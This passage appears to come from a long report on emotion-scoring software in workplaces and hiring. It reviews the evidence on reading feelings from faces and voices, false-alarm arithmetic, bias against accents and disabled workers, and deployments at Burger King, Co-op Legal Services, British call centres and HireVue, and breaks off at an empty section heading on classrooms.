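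According to *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people experiencing one of six emotions showed the predicted facial expression 22% of the time. The correlation between the expression and the emotion was 0.31, which is well above zero but far too low for judging an individual.

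Context can also change what a face means. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that is easy to misread. She is triumphant, having just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open, and a viewer who knows this sees a different emotion in the same face. Barrett and colleagues argue that culture matters too, because a smile or scowl can express different emotions in different places. Software that crops a video frame to the face discards most of this information.

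Researchers who find a stronger link have replied that the older studies used too few emotions and too few people. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. They used the average facial expressions each video produced to predict the average feelings viewers reported. The predictions correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Faces carried information about at least 12 kinds of feeling, and their movements differed between cultures mainly in intensity. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces in photographs and say what the expressions meant, and found 28 distinct dimensions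 of meaning. This is evidence about how people interpret expressions, but it does not show that the people in the photographs felt what others saw. Both papers' lead authors work for Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition software.

I think the two sides disagree less about workplace scoring than about psychology.

Cowen and colleagues found that a single person's expression was only a modest guide to feeling. One viewer's reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. They had told participants to use their faces expressively because some people in the pilot said they had been holding back. Employers often want workers to hide irritation instead. Defenders of the six basic expressions attribute much of the mismatch between face and feeling to display rules and people's efforts to regulate their emotions. Both are common in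 service jobs, so even under the theory most favorable to reading faces, a worker's smile at a customer is poor evidence of how she feels.

### Predicting an outcome

An employer might not care whether a score matches feelings as long as it predicts something useful. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, tested this on 70,450 support chats from an online fundraising platform. A language model, GPT-5.4, labeled the tone of each customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative and, under a separate prompt, estimated the customer's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. Potteiger compared both measures with the ratings customers left on 3,911 of the chats.

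Tone had a correlation of 0.36 with customers' ratings, and estimated satisfaction had a correlation of 0.47. Of the rated chats, 355, or about 9%, had a low rating of 1 to 3. Each measure flagged roughly 30% of these, but only 29% of the chats flagged for negative tone had low ratings, compared with 51% of those flagged for low estimated satisfaction. Tone correctly flagged about 107 chats with unhappy customers and produced about 260 false alarms. One customer wrote civilly about a stuck refund and thanked the agent, then rated the chat a 1, calling it "too convoluted."

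Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the satisfaction estimates, and customers who leave ratings may differ from the other 94%. Still, it is plausible that tone predicts satisfaction poorly, and many call-center dashboards rely on tone. The study scored customers' tone, so it doesn't show whether scores of agents' tone are useful, which is the question that matters most to agents. An employer who grades agents' warmth needs evidence that those grades predict ratings or complaints, after accounting for problems such as failed refunds and missed appointments.

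False alarms become a bigger problem as the event being detected gets rarer. Suppose an employer uses a detector to screen 1,000 calls for hostility by the agent, and the agent was hostile in 20 of them (2%). The detector catches 80% of the hostile calls and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they would look good in a vendor's advertising.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
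|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile calls | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary calls | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 flags, 49 are wrong, or about three in four. The detector makes few mistakes per ordinary call, but there are 49 times as many ordinary calls as hostile ones. In general, if p is the share of calls that are hostile, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of ordinary calls it wrongly flags, the chance that a flag is right is:

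ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the employer would have to cut the false-positive rate, f, from 5% to about 1.6% while still catching 16 of the 20 hostile calls.

How much these false flags matter depends on how the employer uses them. A supervisor who listens to all 65 flagged calls will find 16 hostile ones, while 65 calls picked at random would probably contain one, so reviewing the flagged calls is a good use of her time. But if the software deducts points automatically, an agent who is never hostile will be penalized about 50 times per 1,000 calls.

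### Whom the scores misread

Averaging a worker's scores over a month of calls reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not errors caused by her face or voice, which recur from call to call. The high anger readings for people with downturned mouths in Sun's study were probably errors of this second kind.

Suppose the hostility detector wrongly flags 10% of ordinary calls by agents with a particular accent, instead of 5%. In 1,000 of their calls, it would raise 98 false alarms instead of 49, and only one flag in seven would be correct. If few agents have that accent, the detector's overall accuracy would hardly change.

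The main benchmarks are not much help in finding these gaps, because they usually give one score for all speakers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that emotional expression can differ significantly between groups, and suggest training models to predict a speaker's sex or age as well, but they do not break down their own results. The evidence that does exist is uneven:

- **Gender.** *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech emotion models had higher macro-F1 scores for female speakers. Lower accuracy for men would not necessarily lower their grades, since an error can also make an irritable agent sound cheerful.
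- **Age.** *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a survey in which only 5 of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. That is a reason to expect errors with older workers, though it does not measure them.
- **Language.** Zhang and colleagues found that asking one model to transcribe the speech first improved its results on six of seven natural collections. The exception was Urdu, which probably made up little of the model's training data.
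- **Accent and disability.** *CO-VADA* also lists poorer performance on regional and foreign accents, on elderly voices, and on speech affected by disorders such as dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow. Much of this evidence concerns transcription, but a wrong transcript can produce a wrong emotion score. If the software hears "I can help with that" as "I can't help with that," it may count an unhelpful phrase.

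The effect of race is harder to isolate. In the study of social media posts, Li and colleagues gave each post to three annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Measured against the author's own labels, the similar annotators scored an F1 of 0.32 and the others 0.28. The gap is small and can't be traced to any one trait. But emotion software learns from labels supplied by annotators like these, so if annotators tend to misread a group, the software can learn to misread it too. Telling language models the author's age, gender and race improved their answers only slightly.

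Neurodivergent workers may face a similar problem. Software trained to detect warmth in livelier voices could rate an autistic agent with a naturally even voice as cold, even if her customers like her. A single benchmark score doesn't show how often this happens. To find out, an employer would need people to review both flagged and unflagged calls, with enough calls from each group of workers to compare error rates.

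## Customer service: how scores become prompts, grades and pay

If software misreads a worker's voice, the error does her little harm unless someone acts on the score. In customer service, the mildest use of scores is to tell a manager how a whole restaurant is doing. Employers can also use them to prompt a worker while she is talking to a customer, grade her calls, adjust her pay or discipline her.

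These products measure different things, though press reports often describe them all as rating "friendliness." Suppose the insulted agent recites her employer's compulsory greeting word for word in a flat voice. Software that counts courteous words would credit her for "welcome" and "thank you," and software that checks script compliance would pass her because she said the required sentence at the required point. Software that scores tone would mark her down. A colleague who greets callers warmly in his own words could score well on tone but poorly on courteous words and script compliance.

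| Where | What the software scores | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King (US) | Courteous words | Restaurant managers | Coaching and recognition, according to the company |
| MetLife (US) | Energy, pace and tone of voice | The agent, during the call | A prompt to perk up |
| Co-op Legal Services (UK) | More than 50 aspects of each call | Managers | A grade that managers use to assess performance |
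| Telecom and finance call centers (UK) | Sentiment, and possibly tone | Managers and agents | Changes in variable pay, according to union representatives |
| A Domino's store (US) | Driving, not emotion | Everyone in the store | Write-ups and eventual lockout, according to a driver |

### Courtesy words at Burger King

In February 2026 Burger King said it was testing an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Patty talks to employees through their headsets, telling managers when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke and staff how to make menu items. It can also register when employees say "welcome," "please" and "thank you" (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). The system starts listening when a customer pulls up to order and stops when the car drives away, according to *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers* by NACS, a trade association for convenience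 stores.

Managers can ask Patty how their restaurant scores on friendliness, according to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*. heise online's *Burger King* reports that Thibault Roux, the company's chief digital officer, has said the data is anonymized. In a statement quoted by Durbin, the company said, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," and that it wanted to reinforce good hospitality and help managers recognize their teams. By this account, individual employees face no consequences for what they say. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI*, however, says that Patty rates employees on how friendly they are.

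The two descriptions may be more similar than they look. The Jerusalem Post reports that Burger King wants to give managers a clearer picture of hospitality across different shifts. If one person wears the drive-thru headset all morning, the morning's friendliness figure is that person's figure, and a manager can use the schedule to identify them. Burger King could prevent this by reporting only figures that combine several workers.

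Counting words is also a crude way to measure warmth. A cashier who snarls "please pull forward, thank you" can add more courteous phrases to the total than one who remembers a regular customer's name and usual order. Roux called the keywords one mechanism for working out how to define friendliness, and told interviewers that the company was also looking for ways to capture tone.

Scoring tone would introduce the errors that emotion models make with voices. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, told *Fast Company* that scoring workers on warmth was "sort of pseudoscience" and warned that such tools could penalize people for their accents or disabilities. "Pseudoscience" fits tone scoring better than it fits Patty's original method, because whether someone said "thank you" is a matter of fact. Her warning about accents applies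 to both, since speech recognition can miss a "thank you" that the customer heard clearly.

Burger King planned to bring the platform that includes Patty to all its American restaurants by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness*. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, November 28, 2026) still described Patty as in use. It is unclear how many restaurants have Patty or whether it now scores tone.

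### Prompts during the call

The American insurer MetLife has for years used software that analyzes call-center agents' voices for energy, pace and tone. If an agent sounds tired, Tech Brew reports, a coffee cup pops up on her screen to remind her to perk up. The software came from Cogito, which promised to help employers "implement empathy at scale," as quoted by Christl. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* also describes MetLife's monitoring in the present tense. But both articles summarize the same magazine article, so together they are only modest evidence of what MetLife's agents see today.

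After the caller calls her an idiot, the agent slows down and lowers her voice to hide her anger. Software that measures vocal energy could mistake this for fatigue and show her the coffee cup. If she then spoke in a livelier voice, the caller might find her flippant.

If nobody else sees the cup, she can ignore it, and a mistaken prompt distracts her only briefly. She also learns immediately that the software has judged her, which many graded workers do not. If the software also sent her supervisor a weekly count of the cups, her screen would look the same, but each prompt would be part of a grade, and she would have a reason to obey the ones she thinks are wrong. Whether an employer keeps a record of prompts therefore matters more than how gently it words them.

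News reports have also described a system that scored the smiles of staff at Aeon, a Japanese supermarket chain, and cameras at a Canon office in Beijing that let employees in only if they smiled. It is unclear how either system worked in practice or whether either is still in use. If the door really did open only for a smile, regardless of how the worker felt, it would be enforcement without a supervisor, grade or record. The penalty would be trivial because she could end it at once by smiling, but she could not ignore it as she can ignore a coffee-cup prompt.

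### A grade for every call

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British Co-op group, advises customers on wills, probate and estates. In the late summer of 2026, it began using a system built on an OpenAI model to record, analyze and score calls between customers and dozens of its staff. The *Guardian* revealed this in October, citing a whistleblower who called the system "oppressive and dystopian." Rose (2026) reports in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* that the software assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives it a percentage score. Managers receive pass and fail results and use the data to analyze employees' performance.

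One worker told the newspaper that this differed from having someone occasionally listen in to check compliance, because the software monitored "absolutely every word that you say." Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that staff can be monitored for several hours a day, depending on how long they are on the phone. Some of their callers have recently lost a relative.

A company spokesman said that AI lets it review every conversation, which traditional methods could not do, and so deliver consistently high standards and better-informed support for staff. He described the system as a way of "ensuring empathy remains at the heart of the support we provide." The company also called it a support tool and not a decision-maker, according to bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). The *Guardian* reported that the system is also used to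 find ways to increase sales, which the company's statement does not mention. An adviser on the phone with a widow might reasonably think that offering sympathy and selling are different tasks.

Co-op Legal Services told Rose that it had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative comments about it. This is weak evidence that staff are content. The system was about two months old, and a worker who will speak to a newspaper only anonymously is unlikely to file a grievance under her own name. The anonymous accounts are also weak evidence of what staff think, because they come from one or two unhappy people among dozens.

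It is not clear how many of the 50 or so criteria concern emotion, and so how much emotion affects the overall score. If there were exactly 50 equally weighted criteria and five concerned empathy, an adviser who failed only those five would still score 90%. Her manager would have to look past the percentage to the list of failed criteria to see that they all concerned empathy.

The best models in Laskar and colleagues' tests agreed with the reference answers 88% of the time. At that rate, software answering 50 questions about each call would differ from the reference answers on an average of six. Co-op's system may do better or worse, and some of the disagreements would be the human reviewer's mistakes. Still, neither an adviser nor her manager should assume that six fails mean she did six things wrong.

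The employer's argument for full coverage is sound in one respect. Suppose an agent takes 400 calls a month, and her scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 15 points. A supervisor who grades n calls at random gets an average that typically misses her true monthly average by about:

15 / √n

With four calls, the sampling error is 7.5 points, enough to make a good month look mediocre. Software that grades all 400 calls eliminates this error, but not any consistent bias it has against her voice or accent.

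Full coverage can even soften the effect of a single bad call. If the insulted agent loses her temper once and scores 0 instead of her usual 80, a supervisor who picks four calls has a 1% chance of hearing it. If he does, her average drops by 20 points. Software that scores every call will catch it, but her average drops by only 0.2. The expected drop is the same under both methods, but software removes the small risk of a large one.

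That reasoning applies only if the employer uses the average. If a manager follows up every failed call, an agent with ten bad calls a month will hear about all ten. Under the old method, she would have heard about one bad call roughly every ten months. The Co-op worker who objected to having every word monitored was describing the loss of any conversation that stays between her and the caller, which an average does not capture.

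Similar products were on sale well before Co-op bought its system. Genesys told customers that its cloud software helped 4,000 organizations manage 720,000 workers. Christl's 2023 study of documentation from Genesys and its competitors found dashboards and alerts that help supervisors spot "outliers" and schedule coaching for them. Some products can display performance figures to a whole team on an electronic wallboard, or award workers points through the day for behaving as the employer wants and have them compete with colleagues. These features add peer pressure to pressure from a manager. Christl cautions that it is unclear how employers use them, since the manuals describe only what a customer could switch on.

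Automatic grades can also penalize emotional labor by failing to register it. The Decoder mentions a 2022 *New York Times* investigation into UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, where social workers received lower ratings for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients. The software measured typing, so it counted time spent listening to a distressed person as idle time. This could happen even if everyone at the company valued comforting patients.

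### When scores reach the pay packet

The best evidence on pay comes from Britain, where Pannini and Benassi studied call centers in telecommunications and finance for about a year (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 2026). More than 700 workers in multiple call centers answered their survey in November 2025. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centers about how employers had introduced AI and how it affected staff.

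In the survey, 81.3% of agents were subject to constant voice recording. Pannini and Benassi say that this typically includes sentiment analysis, so the share of agents whose calls are analyzed this way is probably high, but the survey figure doesn't measure it. The figure also covers only those who responded, and workers who dislike monitoring may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. However, whether an employer records calls is a factual question, so resentment is less likely to distort the answers than it would be for a question about morale.

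Employers gave reasons much like Co-op's. The first was that software that analyzes every call should give a more consistent and objective picture of each agent's performance than supervisors got by listening to a sample. The second was that analyzing every call can show managers which problems keep coming up and what training would help. This second reason does not require individual scores, because a company can learn that agents struggle to explain a new tariff without knowing which agents struggle most.

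Union representatives said that sentiment-related metrics could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. The effect on her total pay depends on how much of it is variable. If she earns £2,000 a month, a 40% change is worth £80 (4% of her pay) when £200 is variable, and £240 (12%) when £600 is. The 40% is the highest figure the representatives reported, not an average, and it comes from interviews rather than payroll records. Still, call-center workers are rarely well paid, and even £80 a month is a lot for them to lose over a score that nobody can explain.

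After the software arrived, some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores. A drop could mean that an agent's service had worsened, that supervisors had previously been choosing flattering calls, or that the software was marking her down for something irrelevant. She couldn't tell which without knowing the criteria. Many managers couldn't tell her either, because they seemed to have a limited understanding of the algorithms behind the evaluations.

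Managers and outside developers typically reassured staff that the software analyzes only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the representatives doubted this and suspected that it might also assess tone and the quality of the interaction. Many also thought it could be sensitive to accents and put neurodivergent employees at a disadvantage. Pannini and Benassi report these concerns but did not test the software.

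Even if the reassurance were true, an accent could still cause errors in the transcript, and an autistic agent who states bad news plainly could lose points for her wording alone. The reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the pay scheme, because an employer that adjusts pay according to sentiment is judging more than whether the agent gave the right technical answer.

Pay schemes of this kind exist elsewhere. Christl's study covers performance-based pay in software from NICE, one of Genesys's main competitors. GZERO Media's *Watching workers* describes Riley, a system used at 100 American stores, including some Dairy Queen, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants. Riley evaluates employees' performance and suggests feedback and bonuses. Managers formally decide on the bonuses, but they may have to justify a decision only if it departs from the suggestion.

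### Who can overrule the score

Pannini and Benassi found in their interviews that a manager's ability to correct the software's mistakes was a key factor in whether workers thought the system was fair. At some call centers, agents can ask a manager to review a call that received a negative score, while at others a review is hard to get. Workers appeared less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge scores more easily.

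The finding is plausible, but it does not prove that reviews make the difference. Employers that let workers challenge a score may also pay them better or have stronger unions. Workers may also feel better about a system without its scores becoming more accurate. A review improves accuracy only if someone disputes the score and the manager listens to the call and is willing to disagree with the software. The insulted agent might ask for a review of the call in which the man called her an idiot. She is less likely to notice that the software took a point off each of 200 ordinary calls because of her accent, which could hurt her more.

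In many cases, employers consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, when the representatives could do little about its role in pay or discipline. The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents staff in British telecoms and financial services, has asked the government to require consultation before employers buy such systems. In CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the union accepts that monitoring can bring real benefits in training and quality assurance, but says its own experience has been overwhelmingly negative and that employers mostly use monitoring to intensify work and increase managers' control. The union has an interest in making this criticism, just as Co-op has an interest in talking about coaching, but both agree that monitoring can be useful for training.

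The harshest consequences in recent reporting were write-ups and lockouts, which *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) attributes to an app that scores how Domino's drivers handle their cars, rather than to emotion scores. A trade-press summary of that article, QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), could easily lead a reader to conclude that Burger King fires people for not saying "please," because it lists friendliness among the things that fast-food chains track and then says that some systems produce individual scores that can influence scheduling, discipline and job security.

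The app, made by Drivosity, scores each trip from 0 to 100 for speed, acceleration, braking and cornering. Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas, told Waite that the store displays the results on a leaderboard and expects drivers to stay above 85. Managers write up those who fall short and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system. "Drivosity can effectively fire people," Kearney said. Neither company responded to Waite's request for comment.

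A driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash can lose points for it, much as the insulted agent can lose points for truthfully saying that she can't send a technician. Kearney knows that the app misses such circumstances but, as a driver captain, still has to write up other drivers. As at the better British call centers, a person at the store handles the score before a worker is penalized, but Kearney can't change the score as the British managers can.

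## Emotion scoring in job interviews and classrooms

Employers can also judge applicants' emotional displays. Many now ask applicants to record answers to set questions on a webcam, with no interviewer present, and use software to score the recordings. An employee who disputes a score can ask a manager about it, but an applicant may be told only that the company chose someone else. Some schools have tried software that judges pupils' moods, and the results can affect how people judge their teachers.

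### From an interview question to a score

HireVue has hosted more than 40 million video interviews for over 1,100 customers. Its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how its software scores interviews.

The insulted agent might apply for a support job at another company, one that uses HireVue. The employer first works with HireVue's psychologists to decide which skills and traits, or "competencies," the job requires. HireVue can score 19 competencies from an interview, including communication, adaptability and problem solving. A typical assessment has four to six interview questions and two or three short games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes. The employer decides how long applicants can prepare and whether they can re-record an answer. HireVue recommends allowing unlimited attempts.

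One question might ask about a time she helped an unhappy customer. She describes the man who called her an idiot, and explains that she listened, apologized and found him the earliest appointment she could. The software scores her answer in three steps:

1. A speech-to-text program transcribes it. HireVue reports that the program gets fewer than 10% of words wrong, on average, in American English.
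2. A language model converts the transcript into a list of 768 numbers that represent what the words mean in context. HireVue has trained a separate version for each competency.
3. A statistical model uses those numbers to place the answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert."

The software imitates human judgments. HireVue trained about 60 people to rate recorded answers against written descriptions of weak and strong ones, with two or three people rating each answer. The software's scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the raters' scores, so they account for about half of the variation in those scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48). That is respectable for a task on which people also disagree, but it does not show that high scorers become good employees.

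The raters watched video interviews, so a smile or a lively voice may have swayed them. Because the software analyzes only the applicants' words, it could pick up this influence only if applicants who smiled or sounded lively also tended to choose different words.

To find out what drives a score, HireVue deletes a sentence or phrase from an answer and scores it again. Phrases such as "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" had large effects on adaptability scores. HireVue argues that applicants can't easily inflate their scores with keywords, because the model processes each word in context. But an applicant who can tell a good story about staying calm may score well even if she lost her temper. Under this kind of scoring, the agent has to describe having been warm but doesn't have to sound warm in the interview.

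The recruiter then gets a report that compares the applicant with everyone else who took the assessment. HireVue recommends hiding the numerical scores and sorting applicants into tiers, such as top, middle and bottom. It stresses that the employer sets any cut-off and makes the decision. But a recruiter with thousands of applicants may never watch the bottom tier's videos. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive in 2021, described customers who interviewed thousands of people a day for jobs in hundreds of shops, and said that nobody could do that consistently by hand.

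Automated assessment may well be better than human assessment. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with recorded interviews, an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than human recruiters did, and the recruiters' judgments showed several cognitive biases. This is a good argument for using software to assess interviews, but it does not show that the software should score emotion.

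### How HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue used to analyze faces as well as words. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator. According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, HireVue had said that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of an applicant's score. In a statement from that period, HireVue said that expressions were "a very small percentage of the characteristics" it reviewed. Both statements could be true, because a few characteristics can determine a large share of a score.

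HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. SHRM, a trade association for human-resources staff, quotes executives on the reasons in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Lindsey Zuloaga, the chief data scientist, said that people's words and facial expressions usually "align closely," so facial analysis added little once the software got better at analyzing language. Parker said it "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people." Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) also attributes the decision partly to criticism.

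Zuloaga also said that facial movements had correlated with job performance in some customer-facing roles, "where smiling might be important." So HireVue did not abandon facial analysis because it had found smiles irrelevant to service work. If a job requires smiling, an applicant's smile could predict how well she will do it even if it reveals nothing about how she feels. But an interview shows only that she can smile for a few minutes when she wants a job. The employer needs to know whether she can do it thirty times a day for two years, and how much strain it would cause her.

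HireVue's voice analysis lasted longer than its facial analysis. When HireVue announced the end of facial analysis, EPIC (2021) objected that the company would still analyze speech and intonation. Zuloaga confirmed to SHRM in February 2021 that pauses and tone were small factors in the score, and said HireVue was reviewing them for bias. By March 2022, HireVue (2022) was saying publicly that its tools did not assess any visual or audio aspects of an interview, including tone of voice.

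In its 2026 *AI Readiness Guide*, HireVue still tells employers that none of its products analyzes facial expressions or emotions, and that it scores recorded interviews from the transcript alone. A newer product called AI Interviewer, which holds a conversation with the applicant, can also score spoken English for fluency and pronunciation. This is not emotion scoring, though nerves could make an applicant less fluent. HireVue has stopped reading emotions from applicants' faces and voices, but it still sells employers judgments about their emotional dispositions. Its games measure personality traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability, and the guide lists emotional intelligence among the things games can measure.

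Much of the published information about HireVue is out of date, including some of the company's own. On an undated help page for an older version of its product, HireVue still tells customers that the software analyzes around 25,000 data points, including voice tone, facial expressions and eye movements. Academic papers from 2026 also describe the software as analyzing faces and voices. HireVue's recent statements are better evidence because they are specific and employers rely on them to comply with the law, but they are still the company's own account. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue around the end of 2020 and concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues," but it examined only one representative use, early-career hiring.

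HireVue's policy is weak evidence of what its competitors do. *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services* (Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the websites of 229 companies that offered emotion AI for hiring. The companies promised to fix three problems: inaccurate hiring decisions, poor fit with the organization, and inauthentic applicants. The Decoder reports that products of this kind still analyze video of job interviews. Some employers probably score applicants' faces and voices in 2026, but there is no good estimate of how many, because the websites show only what was for sale and an employer may buy such a product without turning on its emotion features.

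The promise to detect inauthentic applicants is odd, because applicants who believe that software is judging their expressions have a strong reason to fake them. The evidence on self-reports suggests that software trained on observers' labels would have trouble detecting this.

### What applicants do with their faces and voices

Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi interviewed 14 American job seekers who had been through job interviews that used emotion AI. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Andalibi, *Interactions*, 2025) summarizes the results. Applicants commonly worried that they would have to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural but that the software might read as positive. They also feared that the software reflected conventional expectations, such as that women should smile more, and would mark down people who did not meet them. Some worried that companies would sell or leak what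 the software inferred about them.

These job seekers liked only that they could interview remotely and at a time they chose. Andalibi points out that this doesn't require AI. An employer could offer recorded interviews and have a recruiter watch them, but it would lose most of the savings.

For *Surveilling Suitability* (2026), Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled Americans, nine of whom had experience with AI interviews. Some described "masking" their disabilities in interviews by watching their gestures, adjusting their tone of voice and rehearsing answers to come across as non-disabled. They thought masking was necessary to get hired, and they found it physically and emotionally demanding.

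A neurodivergent participant said, "My tone doesn't always sound how I'm meaning it to." They also struggle with eye contact and expected to lose points for it. Another participant finds eye contact painful on some days and doubted that software could work out why, whereas a person could ask. Following a display rule that takes others little effort can use up much of the attention these applicants need to answer the question. A blind participant asked why disabled people should have to accommodate everyone else's norms.

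These interviews are better evidence of what disabled applicants fear and how they prepare than of how software scores them. Kameswaran and colleagues showed participants a HireVue marketing video and told them that tools like HireVue's analyze facial expressions and vocal cues, but HireVue's guide contradicts that description. None of the participants who had done AI interviews had succeeded in them, but with only nine people and no comparison group, it is impossible to say why. Disabled people also face discrimination from human interviewers, as several participants had found.

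Switching to transcripts would help someone who avoids eye contact or has an even voice, but it would help someone with a speech impairment less, because the software scores only the words that the transcription program recognizes. HireVue checked that program's errors by ethnicity and for non-native speakers, and reports error rates of 7% to 10% for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Disability is harder to check because, as ORCAA (2021) noted, applications often don't record it. HireVue therefore lacks the data, and the auditors' proposals on disability were more exploratory as a result. HireVue also filtered out answers with audio problems or too few words when it built its training data. This is sensible for training a model, but it could leave the software with few examples of people who speak unclearly or very briefly.

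### An interviewer who doesn't react

Applicants in an ordinary interview can watch the interviewer's face and explain themselves if she frowns or move on if she nods. One participant in the study by Kameswaran and colleagues has periods of brain fog and relies on asking interviewers to clarify their questions. In an AI interview, this person couldn't see anyone reacting and had little idea how it had gone. Others used interviews to judge the employer. A woman with a limp noticed whether interviewers offered her a choice between the stairs and the elevator without making a fuss, which she can't do in a recorded interview.

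Deep acting is also harder in a recorded interview than on a call with a customer, because there is no interviewer for the applicant to feel warmly toward. An applicant could try to remember a customer she liked, but many will probably just smile at the camera.

In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) cite earlier research in which people interviewed by AI spoke less and showed fewer expressions, largely because of stress, uncertainty and the lack of any response. If software scored those interviews for warmth, it would partly be measuring the effect of being interviewed by AI.

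Sakib and colleagues also analyzed 18,285 Reddit posts, comments and replies about AI interviews. They classed 24% as about how applicants present themselves strategically, 25% as about feeling disrespected, and only 14% as accepting or positive. People who post on forums such as "recruitinghell" are not typical applicants, but their posts show what applicants tell each other to do. The advice is often poor. Grenier (2024) describes applicants and human-resources experts trading "dubious information" about HireVue in the hope of gaining some control over a "faceless gatekeeper." A press report quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI* said that universities made special efforts to teach students how to look and speak for HireVue's software when it still scored faces. HireVue says it removed face scoring in 2020, which would make the advice on how to look out of date.

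Applicants' beliefs about the software can therefore matter as much as what it scores. The best evidence comes from twelve experiments by Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse with more than 13,000 participants. Petrova (2026) describes them in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical when evaluated by artificial intelligence*. In one experiment, participants applied to join a research pool that offered real money, and ranked eight attributes to describe themselves. Those who thought AI would assess them put logical attributes at the top and intuitive ones at the bottom, while those who expected a human assessor gave a more balanced ranking. The researchers found the same tendency among freelancers who applied for an event-planning job on Upwork.

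The change was large enough to affect who gets selected. In a simulation with a strict cut-off for analytical thinking, more than a quarter of the people who passed with an AI assessor would have failed with a human one. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision after an AI screening reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

These experiments measured how people described themselves, not their faces or voices, so Petrova's headline about masking emotions goes a little beyond the evidence. When the researchers asked participants to imagine an AI that was good at understanding feelings, the shift toward logic disappeared, and in some cases participants presented themselves as less analytical than they did to a human. This suggests that applicants who think software is scoring warmth will try to show more of it, whether or not they are warm. An employer looking for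 a sympathetic nurse could instead select applicants who correctly guessed what the software was scoring.

*Kick robots away with heart and head* also reports a laboratory experiment and a scenario experiment in which AI interviews made organizations less attractive to job seekers, partly by provoking negative emotions and partly by reducing trust. The laboratory experiment measured emotion with FaceReader, a program that analyzes facial expressions, so this measure may share some weaknesses of the products applicants dislike.

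An applicant who thinks her score is wrong has few ways to challenge it. HireVue tells applicants to take complaints to the employer, which can ask HireVue how the assessment works. In its 2026 guide, HireVue says every applicant it assesses gets a feedback report, but its 2025 statement lists the report as a setting employers can switch off and includes a sample email that offers feedback only to those who ask. Even with a report, an applicant can't compare her answer with those of the people who advanced. One woman in the study by Kameswaran and colleagues had filed complaints when she believed her disability had affected a hiring decision, but participants thought they would struggle to notice discrimination in AI interviews.

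Applicants can refuse HireVue's AI scoring before they start the interview. The company says that a recruiter then rates their answers on the same scales, and that refusing does not exclude anyone. This protects applicants if the recruiter has time to rate the answers properly. But an applicant who needs the job may worry about looking difficult, and she cannot find out whether refusing would help.

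Small design changes can give applicants some control. Sakib and colleagues built an interview website and tested versions of it on 180 people, in six groups of 30. Being able to edit a response made people feel more competent and in control. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating, and offering both options made it harder to decide what to do. Encouraging feedback felt supportive, while feedback that evaluated the answer was helpful but felt distant. These changes would not make an emotion score more accurate, but they might make the interview feel more responsive.

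### Pupils and their teachers

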